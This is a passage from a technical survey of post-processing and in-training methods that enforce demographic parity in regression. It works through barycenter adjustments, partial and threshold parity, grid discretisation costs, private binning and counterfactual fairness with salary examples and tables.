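When the groups differ in size, the smaller group's predictions change more. If A makes up 20% of the population, the fair salaries are 28, 42 and 56, so members of A gain 8, 12 and 16, while members of B lose 2, 3 and 4.

Chzhen and Schreuder (2020), in *A Minimax Framework for Quantifying Risk-Fairness Trade-off in Regression*, point out that the weights are a choice. Besides population shares, they consider equal weights and weights inversely proportional to group size. With A at 20% of the population, the three options give:

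| Weights (A, B) | Fair salaries | Average salary | Added MSE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Population shares (0.2, 0.8) | 28, 42, 56 | 42 | 38.7 |
| Equal (0.5, 0.5) | 25, 37.5, 50 | 37.5 | 60.4 |
| Inverse (0.8, 0.2) | 22, 33, 44 | 33 | 125.7 |

The average salary before the adjustment was 42, so only weighting by population share leaves the payroll unchanged. This weighting also adds the least error, because it keeps most people close to their original predictions. Inverse weights lower the majority's salaries towards the minority's, so an employer could use them to achieve perfect parity while cutting its wage bill by more than a fifth. Anyone who reports that a company's pay model satisfies demographic parity should therefore state which weights the model uses.

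Chzhen and colleagues calculate the extra pay for a matched pair, one person from each group at the same rank. At the middle rank, the pair's combined pay rises by 9, from 30 + 45 = 75 to 42 + 42 = 84. The total payroll is still unchanged because the population has four members of B for every member of A, and the four lose 3 each while the one gains 12.

### The algorithm

In practice, one has to estimate the ranks and the salaries at each rank from data. The procedure of Chzhen and colleagues has six steps:

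1. Train a base model on labeled data, meaning cases with known outcomes.
2. Take a second sample for which only the features and the group are known, and split each group's part of it in half.
3. Predict a value for everyone in this sample and add a tiny random number to each prediction. Chzhen and colleagues suggest a size of about 0.00001.
4. Sort the predictions in each half. For each group, one sorted list will serve to find ranks and the other to look up values.
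5. For a new person, compute the base prediction, add a tiny random number, and find its position in the first list of that person's group.
6. Read off the value at the same relative position in every group's second list, and average these values using the groups' shares.

Suppose the second sample contains 2,000 people from A and 1,000 from B, so A's lists have 1,000 entries each and B's have 500. A new candidate from A has a base prediction of 33, which falls at position 600 in A's first list, or rank 0.6. If the 600th entry in A's second list is 33 and the 300th in B's is 48, the fair prediction is ⅔ × 33 + ⅓ × 48 = 38. Once the lists are sorted, each new prediction takes only a quick search.

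The random numbers matter when the base model gives many people the same prediction, as decision trees do. Suppose a tree predicts 30 for 40% of group A, while the predictions in B have no ties. Without the random numbers, all these people would share one rank and receive the same adjusted salary. A's distribution would then have 40% of its people at a single value, B's would have no such cluster, and the KS distance would be 0.4. The random numbers spread the tied people over the range of ranks they occupy, which restores parity but makes it random which of them get higher predictions.

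After step 1, the procedure needs no outcomes, because it computes ranks, values at each rank and group shares from the features, the groups and the base model's predictions. An employer could therefore calibrate the adjustment on applicants whose eventual pay nobody knows yet, provided that they resemble the people it will later assess. The approximate parity depends only on the number of people in the second sample, not on the quality of the base model. A poor base model still yields inaccurate predictions, even though they have approximately the same distribution in each group.

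The procedure also needs no grid of permitted predictions. The reduction of Agarwal and colleagues needs one because it enforces a separate constraint at each threshold. Here there are no constraints to enforce. Ranks run evenly from 0 to 1 within every group, and the same curve converts ranks to salaries in every group, so the distributions agree at all thresholds at once. A finite sample limits the output to finitely many values, but these are averages of actual predictions, and they become more closely spaced as the sample grows, without anyone having to choose the spacing.

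### Adjusting part of the way

Someone who finds exact parity too costly can mix the original and the fair predictions. Chzhen and Schreuder worked out the best mixture for a particular measure of unfairness, U, the weighted average squared distance from the groups' distributions to their barycenter. In the example with equal groups, U is 60.4 for the base model, the same number as the error that full parity adds. They then ask for the most accurate predictor whose unfairness is at most a fraction α of the base model's. The answer is

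f_α(x, s) = √α · f(x, s) + (1 − √α) · g(x, s)

and the error it adds is (1 − √α)² · U(f).

| α | Weight on original | Group A | Group B | U | Added MSE | KS distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 20, 30, 40 | 30, 45, 60 | 60.4 | 0 | 2/3 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 21.5, 32.2, 42.9 | 28.5, 42.8, 57.1 | 30.2 | 5.2 | 1/3 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 22.5, 33.8, 45 | 27.5, 41.3, 55 | 15.1 | 15.1 | 1/3 |
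| 0.01 | 0.1 | 24.5, 36.8, 49 | 25.5, 38.3, 51 | 0.6 | 48.9 | 1/3 |
| 0 | 0 | 25, 37.5, 50 | 25, 37.5, 50 | 0 | 60.4 | 0 |

The square roots come from the triangle inequality. If D is the square root of U(f), about 7.8 here, then the groups' original distributions are at least D away from any common distribution in root-mean-square terms. A predictor with unfairness αD² is √α · D away from its own barycenter, so it must move the original predictions by at least (1 − √α)D. The mixture moves them by exactly that much.

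Chzhen and Schreuder emphasize that the first improvements in fairness add little error. Halving the unfairness U adds less than 9% of the error that full parity would add. But because U is a squared quantity, the salary gaps between people of equal rank shrink by only 29% at α = 0.5, from 10, 15 and 20 to about 7, 11 and 14. Halving the gaps themselves requires α = 0.25 and adds 25% of the error that full parity would, which is a less favorable trade-off but still a good one.

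The KS distance, however, stays at 1/3 in this small example until parity is exact. At α = 0.25, an employer with a cutoff of 35 would still choose one person from A and two from B, as with the base model. Chzhen and Schreuder consider U better suited to squared error, partly because it reflects the size of the gaps, which the KS distance ignores. They proved that a low U also keeps the KS distance low if the predictions are not too concentrated, but the bound is loose, since U has to fall by a factor of 16 to halve the bound. Partial adjustment therefore offers little assurance to someone who mainly cares who passes a cutoff.

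A relative target has another drawback. A model that starts out very unfair may still be very unfair after a 50% improvement. Wang and colleagues avoid this with their absolute limit ε on the Wasserstein distance between groups. For two groups and squared error they found explicit solutions, all of which keep the weighted average at each rank and change only the gap around it. The choice of distance determines which gaps shrink. With a tolerance of 10 (thousand), the original gaps of 10, 15 and 20 become:

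| Distance limited to 10 | Rule | New gaps | Added MSE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| W₁, average gap | Subtract the same amount from every gap | 5, 10, 15 | 6.3 |
| W₂, root-mean-square gap | Multiply every gap by the same factor | 6.4, 9.6, 12.9 | 7.7 |
| W_∞, largest gap | Cap every gap at the tolerance | 10, 10, 10 | 10.4 |

The W₂ rule leads to the same mixtures as Chzhen and Schreuder's formula. The W₁ rule adds the least error here because an average gap of 10 is the weakest of the three requirements. However, the W₁ rule can eliminate small gaps while leaving large ones. With a tolerance of 5, the lowest-ranked people would be paid the same in both groups, but the highest-ranked would still be 10 apart. Only the W_∞ rule lets an employer promise employees that nobody's pay will differ from that of their counterpart in the other group by more than a stated sum.

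With more than two groups, the W₁ and W₂ problems generally have to be solved numerically. Wang and colleagues do this at evenly spaced ranks, alternating small steps that reduce the error with corrections that bring the predictions back within the tolerance and restore the order within each group. The W_∞ problem is simpler. At each rank, all groups' predictions must fit into an interval of width ε, so it is enough to find the best position for that interval, move any prediction outside it to the nearer end, and then put each group's results back in order.

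### Other ways of counting errors

Squared error is the wrong measure for some tasks. An insurer may want to predict a high quantile of claims, and a dataset with a few wildly wrong entries needs a loss that gives them less influence. Feng and colleagues showed that, for a broad range of losses, the best fair predictor still finds a person's rank within their own group and converts it to a prediction using one curve shared by all groups, but that curve need no longer be the average of the groups' predictions.

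At each rank, the curve takes the value that minimizes the expected loss across the groups. This is the weighted average for both squared error and cross-entropy, the usual loss for predicted probabilities. Poisson regression, which predicts counts, normally models the logarithm of the expected count, but the solution averages the expected counts themselves.

Minimizing absolute error gives a different compromise from minimizing squared error. Suppose again that A is 20% of the population, and that at the middle rank everyone in A earns exactly 30 and everyone in B exactly 45. Average absolute error is lowest when everyone at that rank is predicted to earn 45, the majority's salary, whereas squared error would give 42. If actual salaries scatter around the predictions, the best value for absolute error is the median salary at that rank across both groups. This median depends on the form of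 the scatter, so in general it can't be calculated from the base predictions alone.

Feng and colleagues therefore estimate the curve from outcomes:

1. Train a separate model for each group with the chosen loss.
2. Compute each person's rank within their group.
3. Pool everyone and fit a single non-decreasing curve that predicts the outcome from the rank.

The last step can use isotonic regression, which merges neighbors that are out of order. Under squared error, outcomes of 28, 36, 34 and 50 at successive ranks would become 28, 35, 35 and 50. The alternative is a smooth curve built from splines. Either way, the predictions stay continuous in principle, with no grid, and parity follows from using a common curve. But step 3 needs known outcomes, so the method loses the advantage of calibrating on unlabeled data.

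The theory also assumes that a single score captures everything the features and the group reveal about the outcome. This assumption would fail if, among people with the same predicted salary, actual salaries varied more in A than in B. Wang and colleagues note that this does not matter for squared error, because the variation adds the same amount to every predictor's error. It could matter a great deal for quantiles, since a high quantile depends directly on the variation.

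Feng and colleagues tested quantile regression on Communities and Crime, with communities divided into four groups by predominant race. They used the pinball loss, which for the 75th percentile penalizes a prediction that is too low three times as much as one that is too high by the same amount. Over 100 random splits of the data, their method had a lower loss than the earlier fair quantile regression of Liu and colleagues (2022), while keeping the KS distance low. The earlier method finds the fair predictor closest to the original in squared distance, which is not the same as the one with the lowest pinball loss. It also estimates a separate quantile curve for each group, and these curves can be unreliable when a group is small.

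In a simulation with occasional extreme outcomes, Feng and colleagues used the Huber loss, which penalizes small errors by their square but large errors only in proportion to their size. Their method reduced unfairness whether the built-in gap between the groups was small or five times as large, but it lost more accuracy with the larger gap. The theory assumes separate samples for the base model and the curve, but all these experiments used the same training data for both.

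### Parity at chosen points and in the tails

Two papers from the spring of 2026 bring partial parity to post-processing. Charpentier and colleagues require parity only at selected thresholds. In the strictest version, the user fixes both a threshold and the share of each group's predictions that must fall at or below it, for example one third at or below 35. A looser version requires only that the shares be equal across groups.

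For the strict version, the adjusted prediction is the value y on a grid that minimizes

p_s · (y − f(x, s))² + Σ_m λ_{s,m} · 1{y ≤ z_m}

where z_m are the thresholds and 1{y ≤ z_m} equals 1 if y is at or below the threshold and 0 otherwise. The number λ_{s,m} is a charge, or if negative a reward, for placing a member of group s there. These charges resemble the prices in the reduction of Agarwal and colleagues, but no model has to be retrained. The algorithm finds them by solving a convex problem on unlabeled data, and then moves each prediction only if the charge it avoids, or the reward it gains, outweighs the added error.

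In the salary example, two people in A but only one in B have predictions at or below 35. With predictions in whole thousands, a suitable charge on group A raises its prediction of 30 to 36 and changes no others. This adds 6 to the MSE, a tenth of what full parity adds. The groups remain very different above the threshold, with 36 and 40 in A against 45 and 60 in B, and the KS distance is still 2/3.

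Charpentier and colleagues also argue that averaging quantiles can be sensitive to outliers. If the prediction for the best-paid person in B were 600 instead of 60, the barycenter would assign 320 to the best-paid person in each group, while the rule for the threshold at 35 would not change. But a badly chosen target can increase error. In simulations where they fixed the thresholds at one group's own quartiles, only the other group's predictions had to be adjusted, and the error could rise when the target was far from that group's original predictions.

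Le Nhat, Denis and Hebiri (2026), in *Demographic Parity Tails for Regression*, require parity everywhere above a threshold c. Their example is a hospital that uses predicted risk to decide which patients need intensive monitoring. Differences among low-risk patients may not matter there, but high-risk patients should be treated alike whatever their group. The user also sets r, the share of each group that stays at or below the threshold. The adjusted prediction at rank u in group s is then

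- min(c, Q_s(u)) if u ≤ r, so people in the lower part keep their own prediction unless it exceeds the threshold;
- max(c, Σ_s′ p_s′ · Q_s′(u)) if u > r, so people in the upper part get the groups' average, or the threshold if that is higher.

Like the algorithm of Chzhen and colleagues, the estimation uses unlabeled data, sorts the predictions and adds a little noise. It needs no grid. Partial parity, as defined by He and colleagues, fixes an interval of ranks, whereas the threshold here is a predicted value.

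With c = 35 in the salary example, r determines what happens to the middle-ranked people. If r is one third, both of them move to 37.5, giving 20, 37.5 and 50 in A and 30, 37.5 and 50 in B, at an added MSE of 52.1. If r is two thirds, the person in A stays at 30 and the person in B drops from 45 to 35, for a slightly lower added MSE of 50.0. A second version of Le Nhat and colleagues' method searches for the r that adds the least MSE. Here it would choose two thirds, and so lower one person's prediction by 10 to keep that person out of the upper part. Their requirement also adds much more MSE than equal shares at the single threshold of 35, and not much less than the 60.4 for full parity, because most of the unfairness in this example is in the upper part of the distribution.

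If the groups' average just above rank r is lower than c, the formula places people exactly on the threshold, where they no longer count as above it. The algorithm therefore places them slightly higher, by 0.00001 in the experiments. No best predictor exists in this case, because a smaller increase would always be slightly better.

Le Nhat and colleagues tested the method with random forests on Law School, Communities and Crime, and a dataset of California house values split into north and south. On all three, lowering the threshold moved the results gradually from those of the base model to those of full parity, as MSE rose and KS distance fell. In the simulations, the method also left a gap in one group's predictions just below the threshold and a cluster in the other group's just above it. A small change in the base prediction can then carry a person across the gap, which is awkward if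 a hospital also uses the threshold to decide whom to monitor.

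## What does it cost to round a continuous prediction to a grid?

A grid reduces demographic parity from infinitely many conditions to a few. If a model can only predict salaries of 10, 30 or 50 thousand, two groups have the same distribution of predictions when the share receiving 10 is the same in both groups and so is the share receiving 30, since everyone else receives 50.

These conditions are also easy to work with if the predictor may be randomised. Let π(y | x) be the probability that someone with features x receives the grid value y. Parity then requires

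E[π(y | x) | group s] = E[π(y | x)] for every group s and grid value y.

Both sides of the parity constraint are averages of the probabilities π, and the expected squared error is also linear in π. Finding the best π is therefore a linear program, a standard kind of problem with reliable solvers. *Regression under demographic parity constraints via unlabeled post-processing*, by Taturyan, Chzhen and Hebiri, starts from this observation. The yes/no indicators that make parity hard to train for are not a problem here, because the unknowns are the probabilities.

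Using a grid reduces accuracy, adds computing time and takes effort to choose the grid's range and spacing, but predictions on a grid can satisfy parity exactly. In their experiments, Agarwal and colleagues used multiples of 1/40. A prediction rounded down to one of these multiples is at least 0.51 only if it is at least 0.525, the next multiple up. So if every group has the same share of predictions at or above each of the 40 grid values, the shares are also equal at every other threshold.

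Deza and colleagues leave the predictions continuous and use a grid only as a list of thresholds at which to compare the groups' shares. This avoids rounding error but can miss differences between the thresholds. With thresholds at 20, 40 and 60, a model that predicts 25 for everyone in A and 35 for everyone in B passes every check, although its KS distance is 1.

### Rounding error

Rounding the best predictor increases its MSE by exactly the mean squared rounding error. Among people with the same prediction, the actual outcomes average to that prediction, so shifting it adds the square of the shift to their MSE. If the grid values are a distance h apart and the predictions are spread smoothly between them, the rounding errors are spread evenly from −h/2 to h/2, and their mean square is h²/12.

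| Steps | Added MSE on a scale from 0 to 1 | Spacing for salaries from 0 to 100 | Added MSE for salaries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 0.0033 | 20 | 33.3 |
| 10 | 0.0008 | 10 | 8.3 |
| 20 | 0.0002 | 5 | 2.1 |
| 40 | 0.00005 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 0.000008 | 1 | 0.1 |

Doubling the number of steps divides the added error by four, so even a moderately fine grid adds almost no error. In the salary example, where full parity adds 60.4 to the MSE, a 40-step grid would typically add another 0.5.

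Rounding to a coarse grid can add substantial error. In that example, the barycenter predictions for both groups are 25, 37.5 and 50. Rounding them to the grid 10, 30, 50 gives 30, 30 and 50, and raises the added MSE from 60.4 to 87.5. The extra 27.1 is the mean square of the three rounding errors, 5, 7.5 and 0. Rounding also ties the two lower-ranked people in each group, so an employer who wants to interview the top two in each group can no longer tell from the predictions who comes second. Ties remain common on finer grids. With 10,000 applicants and 40 values, each value has an average of 250 applicants, and choosing among them requires another rule.

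Rounding down, as Agarwal and colleagues do, makes predictions too low by half a grid step (h/2) on average. It adds h²/3 to the mean squared error, four times as much as rounding to the nearest value. Adding half a step back to every prediction removes the difference.

Published guarantees are much looser than h²/12. Agarwal and colleagues proved that N steps add at most 1/N to the expected loss. Their loss is half the squared error, so the guarantee allows 40 steps to add up to 0.05 to the MSE, about a thousand times the figure in the table. If outcomes between 0 and 1 have a standard deviation of 0.2, predicting the average for everyone satisfies parity with an MSE of 0.04, so the guarantee does not rule out a model worse than that. The guarantee is loose because it covers any loss that does not change too steeply, so the proof cannot rely on errors canceling out as they do under squared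 error.

### Computing time

Each extra grid threshold adds constraints. Agarwal and colleagues train their models by solving a game with two Lagrange multipliers for each group and threshold, so two groups and 40 thresholds need 160 multipliers, and 400 thresholds need 1,600. Updating the multipliers takes little time, since most of the computation goes into finding the best model for their current values.

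One version of the method turns that search into a classification problem. For each person and each threshold z, a classifier predicts whether the prediction should be at least z. A yes adds z − y to the loss, where y is the person's outcome. For someone with an outcome of 0.6, a yes lowers the loss by 0.1 at a threshold of 0.5 and raises it by 0.1 at 0.7. Summed over all thresholds, these terms reproduce the squared error, apart from rounding, and the method adds the fairness penalties to them. But each person appears in the training data once per threshold, so with 40 thresholds, half of the Law School dataset, about 10,300 students, becomes about 413,000 examples. In theory the number of thresholds should grow with the square root of the sample size, so a sample 100 times as large would produce a training set 1,000 times as large. Agarwal and colleagues ran this version only on datasets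 of about 2,000 cases.

The least-squares version keeps the training set at its original size by giving each person one new target. The target depends only on the person's group and rounded outcome, so with two groups and 40 steps there are at most 160 targets to calculate. In most of the reported tests, this version gave about the same trade-off between accuracy and fairness and ran much faster.

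Using more thresholds makes little difference to how well fairness carries over to new data. The theorem of Agarwal and colleagues includes a margin for sampling error, which depends on the number of thresholds only through the square root of a logarithm. With two groups and 95% confidence, going from 40 to 400 thresholds raises that term by about 12%.

### Choosing the range

A grid needs a lowest and a highest value. Grade point averages have both, but salaries have no natural maximum. If the grid stops at 100, someone whose best prediction is 140 can receive at most 100, which adds 1,600 to that person's squared error. Setting the top at 1,000 avoids this, but 40 steps are then 25 apart and add about 52 to the MSE, nearly as much as full parity does in the salary example. More steps restore the accuracy but add constraints. Taturyan and colleagues regard the need to know the range in advance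 as the main theoretical limitation of their method.

### Recalibration with a charge for each value

*Fair Regression via Plug-in Estimator and Recalibration With Statistical Guarantees* (Chzhen, Denis and colleagues, 2020) presents a post-processing method called recalibration. Like the barycenter method, which the same five researchers published that year, recalibration is group-aware and adjusts any base model's predictions using unlabeled data, but it chooses each prediction from a grid of 2L + 1 values between −M and M.

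For two groups, the method sets a number λ for every grid value. It is a charge for placing a member of one group there and an equal reward for placing a member of the other. Each person receives the value y that minimizes

p_s · (f(x, s) − y)² ± λ_y

where p_s is the group's share of the population and the sign depends on the group. The charges come from a convex problem that balances the two groups' demand for each value.

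On the grid 10, 30, 50, the nearest value for the person in B at 45 is 50. Moving that person down to 30 adds ½ × 225 − ½ × 25 = 100 to the error, so a charge of 150 on members of B at 50 is enough to move them. The person in B at 60 stays at 50, because moving to 30 would add 400. In A, the matching reward of 150 moves the person at 40 up to 50 but leaves the person at 30 in place, because that move would add 200. The person in A at 20 is equally far from 10 and 30, so a small charge on members of A at 10 moves that person to 30. Both groups end up at 30, 30 and 50. Without the grid, the method would need a separate charge for every possible salary.

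The number of values affects accuracy and fairness in opposite ways. Chzhen and colleagues showed that the grid adds at most

2σM/L + M²/L²

to the MSE of the best fair predictor, where σ is the standard deviation of the outcome. This bound falls as L grows, although like that of Agarwal and colleagues it is loose. On a range of width 1 with 40 steps and σ = 0.2 it is about 0.011, some 200 times h²/12. Unfairness, on the other hand, is at most of order √(L/N), where N is the number of people used for recalibration, because a finer grid leaves fewer people per value from which to estimate the charges. They measure unfairness by total variation distance, the largest difference between the groups' shares in any set of values, which is at least as large as the KS distance.

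They recommend setting L to the fourth root of N. With 10,000 people, that means L = 10, or 21 values, and a million people give about 64 values. The bound on unfairness then shrinks as N to the power −3/8, so halving it takes about six times as many people, while halving the bound on added error takes 16 times as many. As with the barycenter method, the base model's accuracy affects only the bound on error.

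Charpentier and colleagues, whose method for parity at chosen thresholds uses similar charges, choose the grid size by a different rule. They bound the added error by a multiple of 1/K, where K is the number of grid values, and the unfairness by a multiple of √(1/N) + K²/N. Balancing the two bounds gives K equal to the cube root of N, or about 22 values for 10,000 people.

Their simulations did not follow this rule. Each used 4,000 cases in total and a grid of 201 values, whereas a grid chosen by the rule would have at most 16. At these settings K²/N is at least 10, while a difference between shares cannot exceed 1, so the theoretical bound is uninformative unless its unknown constant is very small. The constraints still substantially reduced the differences at the chosen thresholds. Such rules describe how a grid should grow with the sample, but they are a poor guide to how many values to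 use for a particular dataset.

### Smoothing the choice of value

The post-processor of Taturyan and colleagues handles a harder case, in which the method does not know a person's group at the moment of prediction. It also allows several groups and a tolerance ε_s for each. The linear program at the start of this section describes the problem exactly but becomes very large with many grid values and groups. They therefore change the objective slightly, by adding a term that rewards randomness:

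expected squared error − (1/β) × entropy of the prediction

Entropy is 0 when a person always receives the same value and is highest when all values are equally likely. The new problem has a solution with an explicit formula,

π(y | x) ∝ exp( β · [ c_y(x) − (η(x) − y)² ] )

where η(x) is the base prediction and c_y(x) is an adjustment for fairness. Values close to the base prediction are the most likely, and β controls how strongly. Take a grid of multiples of 5 and a base prediction of 33. Before any adjustment, β = 0.1 gives a 62% chance of 35 and a 37% chance of 30. With β = 1 the chance of 35 is over 99%.

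The adjustment c_y(x) comes from two prices per group and value. One rises when the group receives the value too often and the other when it receives it too rarely. Each price affects a person according to how much likelier than average that person is to belong to the group, which the method estimates from the features. The procedure is:

1. On labeled data, train a base model for the outcome and a second model for the probability of belonging to each group.
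2. Choose the range, L and β, build the grid of 2L + 1 values, and set all prices to zero. At this point the predictor is accurate but unfair.
3. Take one unlabeled person at a time, compute the probability of each value at the current prices, and move the prices a little in the direction that reduces the violations.
4. For each new person, compute the probabilities at the final prices and draw a prediction.

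The third step solves the dual problem by minimizing a smooth convex function of the Lagrange multipliers. One person's data gives an unbiased estimate of the function's gradient, so the method can work through a stream of data without storing it. The gradient's entries measure how far each share is from its tolerance. Every constraint holds if each entry is zero, or positive where the multiplier is already at its minimum of zero. The usual guarantee, that the function is close to its minimum, would give a much weaker bound on unfairness. Taturyan and colleagues therefore use a variant of gradient descent designed to make the gradient itself small.

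A higher β makes predictions more precise, but it also makes the dual function curve more sharply, so the algorithm has to take smaller steps. The curvature is at most 2βσ², where σ² depends on group sizes. It is 2 for two equal groups but about 9 if one group is 10% of the population. In the theory, β is T/(8 log₂ T) and L is √T, where T is the number of steps in the third stage, each with a new person. Both the excess error and the constraint violations then shrink roughly as 1/√T.

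With 10,000 people and a range from −1 to 1, these rules give β ≈ 94 and 201 values. If the range stands for salaries from 0 to 100 (in thousands), the grid values are 0.5 apart and rounding adds only 0.02 to the MSE. At moderate sample sizes like this one, the smoothing adds far more error because it randomizes predictions. On a grid this fine, the formula spreads a person's predictions in a bell curve with variance 1/(2β), which is about 13 on the salary scale, or a standard deviation of 3.6 thousand. With a million people, the standard deviation falls to about 0.4 thousand.

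### Small gaps that add up

The tolerance ε applies to each grid value separately, and small gaps can add up to a large KS distance. Suppose there are ten values, two groups of equal size, and 10% of the population at each value. Group A has 11% of its members at each of the five lowest values and 9% at each of the five highest, and group B has the reverse. Each group's share differs from the population's by only one percentage point at every value. But 55% of A and 45% of B are at the five lowest values, so the KS distance between the groups is 0.1.

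With m values and two equal groups, the KS distance can reach about m times ε. For example, a tolerance of 0.001 with 201 values permits a KS distance of 0.2. Taturyan and colleagues note that ε can shrink along with 1/√T without slowing the method's convergence. But with a grid of about 2√T values, the worst-case KS distance then has no useful limit, however large the sample. Gaps with random signs would mostly cancel, so actual distances should be well below the worst case. But a base model that favors B tends to leave A with too many low predictions and too few high ones, and gaps in that pattern add up.

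A coarser grid would lower the worst case from the tolerances. If L is the fourth root of T, as in the earlier recalibration method, and ε is 1/√T, that worst case is about 0.2 for 10,000 people and 0.06 for a million. The rounding error for 10,000 people would rise from 0.02 to about 2, which is still much less than the smoothing adds.

Another solution is to constrain the share of predictions at or below each value, as Agarwal and colleagues do. Their slack then directly bounds the largest difference between each group's cumulative shares and the population's, however many thresholds there are. Charpentier and colleagues also match cumulative shares. The linear program could do the same, because cumulative shares, like the shares at single values, are linear in the probabilities.

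### Bins for privacy

Sometimes the grid serves a purpose other than fairness. Xian, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Differentially Private Post-Processing for Fair Regression*, wanted to adjust predictions without revealing anything much about the people in the calibration sample. Their standard is differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's record can change the result. If two samples differ in one record, the probability of any outcome may differ by at most a factor of e^ε, so a smaller ε means more privacy. (This ε has nothing to do with the fairness tolerance.)

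Parity conflicts with privacy because enforcing parity requires precise statistics about each group, and a private algorithm can use only noisy ones. Xian and colleagues cite earlier proofs that no private algorithm can generally guarantee fairness on its own training data unless it predicts the same number for everyone. A predictor that is fair on one sample may be unfair on another that differs by a single person, and a private algorithm must be almost as likely to produce that predictor from either sample. The fairness guarantees can therefore hold only with high probability.

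Their method is a barycenter method with bins:

1. Choose an interval that contains all predictions, and divide it into k bins. Replace each prediction by the midpoint of its bin, and compute the share of the sample in each combination of group and bin.
2. Add random noise from a Laplace distribution with scale 2/(nε) to every share, where n is the sample size. Noise can make a share negative, so repair each group's cumulative curve to make it rise steadily from 0 to 1.
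3. With a linear program, find the best common distribution on the midpoints and the cheapest way of moving each group to it.

The last step may split a bin at random, for example by moving 30% of its members up one bin. This step uses only the noisy shares, so it reveals nothing further. The interval has to come from prior knowledge, because a range taken from the data could expose the person with the highest prediction.

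The algorithm can also aim for approximate parity. It maps each group's predictions to a separate target distribution within a KS distance of α/2 of a common one, so that no two groups differ by more than α.

Binning makes privacy possible by giving the algorithm a finite list of counts to add noise to, but every additional bin means another noisy count. With 1,000 people and ε = 1, the noise in each count has a standard deviation of about 2.8 people. If group A has 100 members, ten bins hold ten of them each on average, and the noise is tolerable. With fifty bins, the average is only two, which is smaller than the noise. Some of the noise cancels in the cumulative shares, but before the repair, A's share in the lower half of the range would still typically be off by about 4 or 5 percentage points with ten bins and by 10 points with fifty. The errors are larger for smaller groups because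 the noise is the same size for every group.

Xian and colleagues conclude that using fewer bins always improves fairness but increases error. With a single bin, everyone receives the same prediction, so parity is perfect. The best number of bins rises with the sample size and falls as the privacy guarantee gets stronger. Rounding error grows only with the square of the bin width, so a small sample is a good reason to use wide bins.

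The method protects only the calibration sample. The people whose data trained the base model need a private training method of their own.

### Bins for ability

A prediction is counterfactually fair if the person would have received the same one as a member of another group. The method in *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues, 2026) needs bins to achieve this, but it does not round the predictions. In the paper's example, a student's underlying ability and gender both influence homework and class participation, which in turn influence grades. The counterfactual prediction is what the model would predict for a student of the same ability but another gender, with fresh random influences such as a distracting neighbor.

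Under the causal model of Generali Lince and colleagues, counterfactual fairness is equivalent to demographic parity at every level of ability, so the best fair predictor comes from applying the barycenter method among people of equal ability. But because ability is continuous, no two students have exactly the same value, and there is nobody to rank a student against. They therefore divide ability into L intervals and apply the method within each one.

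Wide intervals leave some unfairness undetected. Suppose the model favors group A by 2 points at the lower end of an interval and group B by 2 points at the upper end. The two groups' distributions over the whole interval may be identical, in which case the method changes nothing. With L intervals, this undetected unfairness is of order 1/L if the distributions change smoothly with ability. Narrow intervals contain too few people to estimate ranks well, which adds an error of order √(L/n) for a sample of n people. The best compromise is to let L grow as the cube root of n. The bound on unfairness then shrinks at about n^(−1/3), so halving it takes roughly eight times as many people.

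For two groups and distributions that change at a moderate rate (a Lipschitz constant of 1), the formula gives 9 intervals for 2,000 people and 19 for 20,000. With 2,000 people, each interval contains about 220 of them. A group that makes up 10% of an interval has about 22 members in it, and the method uses half of these to find ranks and half to look up values. The formal guarantee needs far more data. If predictions range from −1 to 1, its upper bound on unfairness exceeds the maximum possible unfairness until the sample reaches about 2.6 million people.

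Generali Lince and colleagues proved that, under the same smoothness assumptions, no method can estimate the best fair predictor with a mean squared error that shrinks faster than n^(−1/3) in the worst case. Better bins would therefore not remove this loss of accuracy, which comes from requiring parity at every level of a continuous variable. For ordinary demographic parity, an output grid is convenient, but some methods can do without one.

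Their experiments suggest that the method behaves better than the guarantee. On synthetic data, unfairness fell as they added intervals and leveled off near the number that the theory recommends. On the Law School data they compared Black and white students and used a causal model to infer ability:

| Method | Error (RMSE) | Counterfactual unfairness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | 1 | 1 |
| Prediction from ability alone | 1.086 | 0.0015 |
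| Ordinary barycenter method | 1.052 | 0.088 |
| Barycenter within ability intervals | 1.054 | 0.009 |

Dividing students by ability cut counterfactual unfairness to about a tenth of what the ordinary barycenter method left, with almost no further loss of accuracy. But when a neural network was used to infer ability instead, dividing students by ability reduced unfairness only to 0.2 relative to the base model, and the ordinary barycenter method raised it to 16.6. How one estimates unobserved ability can therefore matter far more than the number of intervals.

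### Does post-processing need a grid?

Zuo, Zhu and Khalili (2025) state in *Post-processing for Fair Regression via Explainable SVD* that post-processing methods for regression have to discretise the target distribution. They add that the target must therefore be bounded, and that the step width can greatly affect performance. Their own method, which changes the weights of a neural network, avoids discretisation.

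The claim holds for several post-processing methods but not for all of them, and some in-training methods use grids too:

| Method | Stage | What the grid divides | Rounds predictions? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agarwal and colleagues, demographic parity | In training | Predictions and thresholds | Yes |
| Agarwal and colleagues, bounded group loss | In training | Nothing | No |
| Deza and colleagues | In training | Thresholds | No |
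| Plug-in recalibration | Post-processing | Predictions | Yes |
| Taturyan and colleagues | Post-processing | Predictions | Yes |
| Xian and colleagues | Post-processing | Predictions | Yes |
| Generali Lince and colleagues | Post-processing | Ability | No |
| Barycenter method with sorted samples | Post-processing | Nothing | No |

The method in the last row is the clearest counterexample, because it works with ranks and so needs neither a step width nor a known range. Zuo and colleagues describe it with a formula that contains only cumulative distributions and quantiles, while their formula for the method of Xian and colleagues includes a discretiser. They still ran both methods with bins, using 36 on Law School data and 18 on COMPAS.

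Rounding to bins probably did little harm to accuracy. On COMPAS, where the outcome is 0 or 1, rounding to 18 bins adds about 0.0003 to the MSE, but the barycenter method's MSE rose from 0.185 to 0.403. Something else must account for nearly all of that increase. One possible cause is that Zuo and colleagues gave the method groups predicted by another model, although it needs the true groups.

They also used bins to measure the KS distance, which is likewise unnecessary because sorting the predictions gives the exact distance on a test set. Binning compares the groups only at the bin edges, so it can underestimate the distance but never overestimate it.

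A method's need for a grid depends more on whether it can use ranks than on when it intervenes. A method that does not know a person's group cannot compute that person's rank within the group, and Taturyan and colleagues use a grid for this case.

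## Can predictions be made fair without knowing each person's group?

The barycenter method needs the sensitive attribute of everyone it makes a prediction for. Many organizations do not collect this information, and others are not allowed to use it. The method also treats people with identical features differently if their groups differ.

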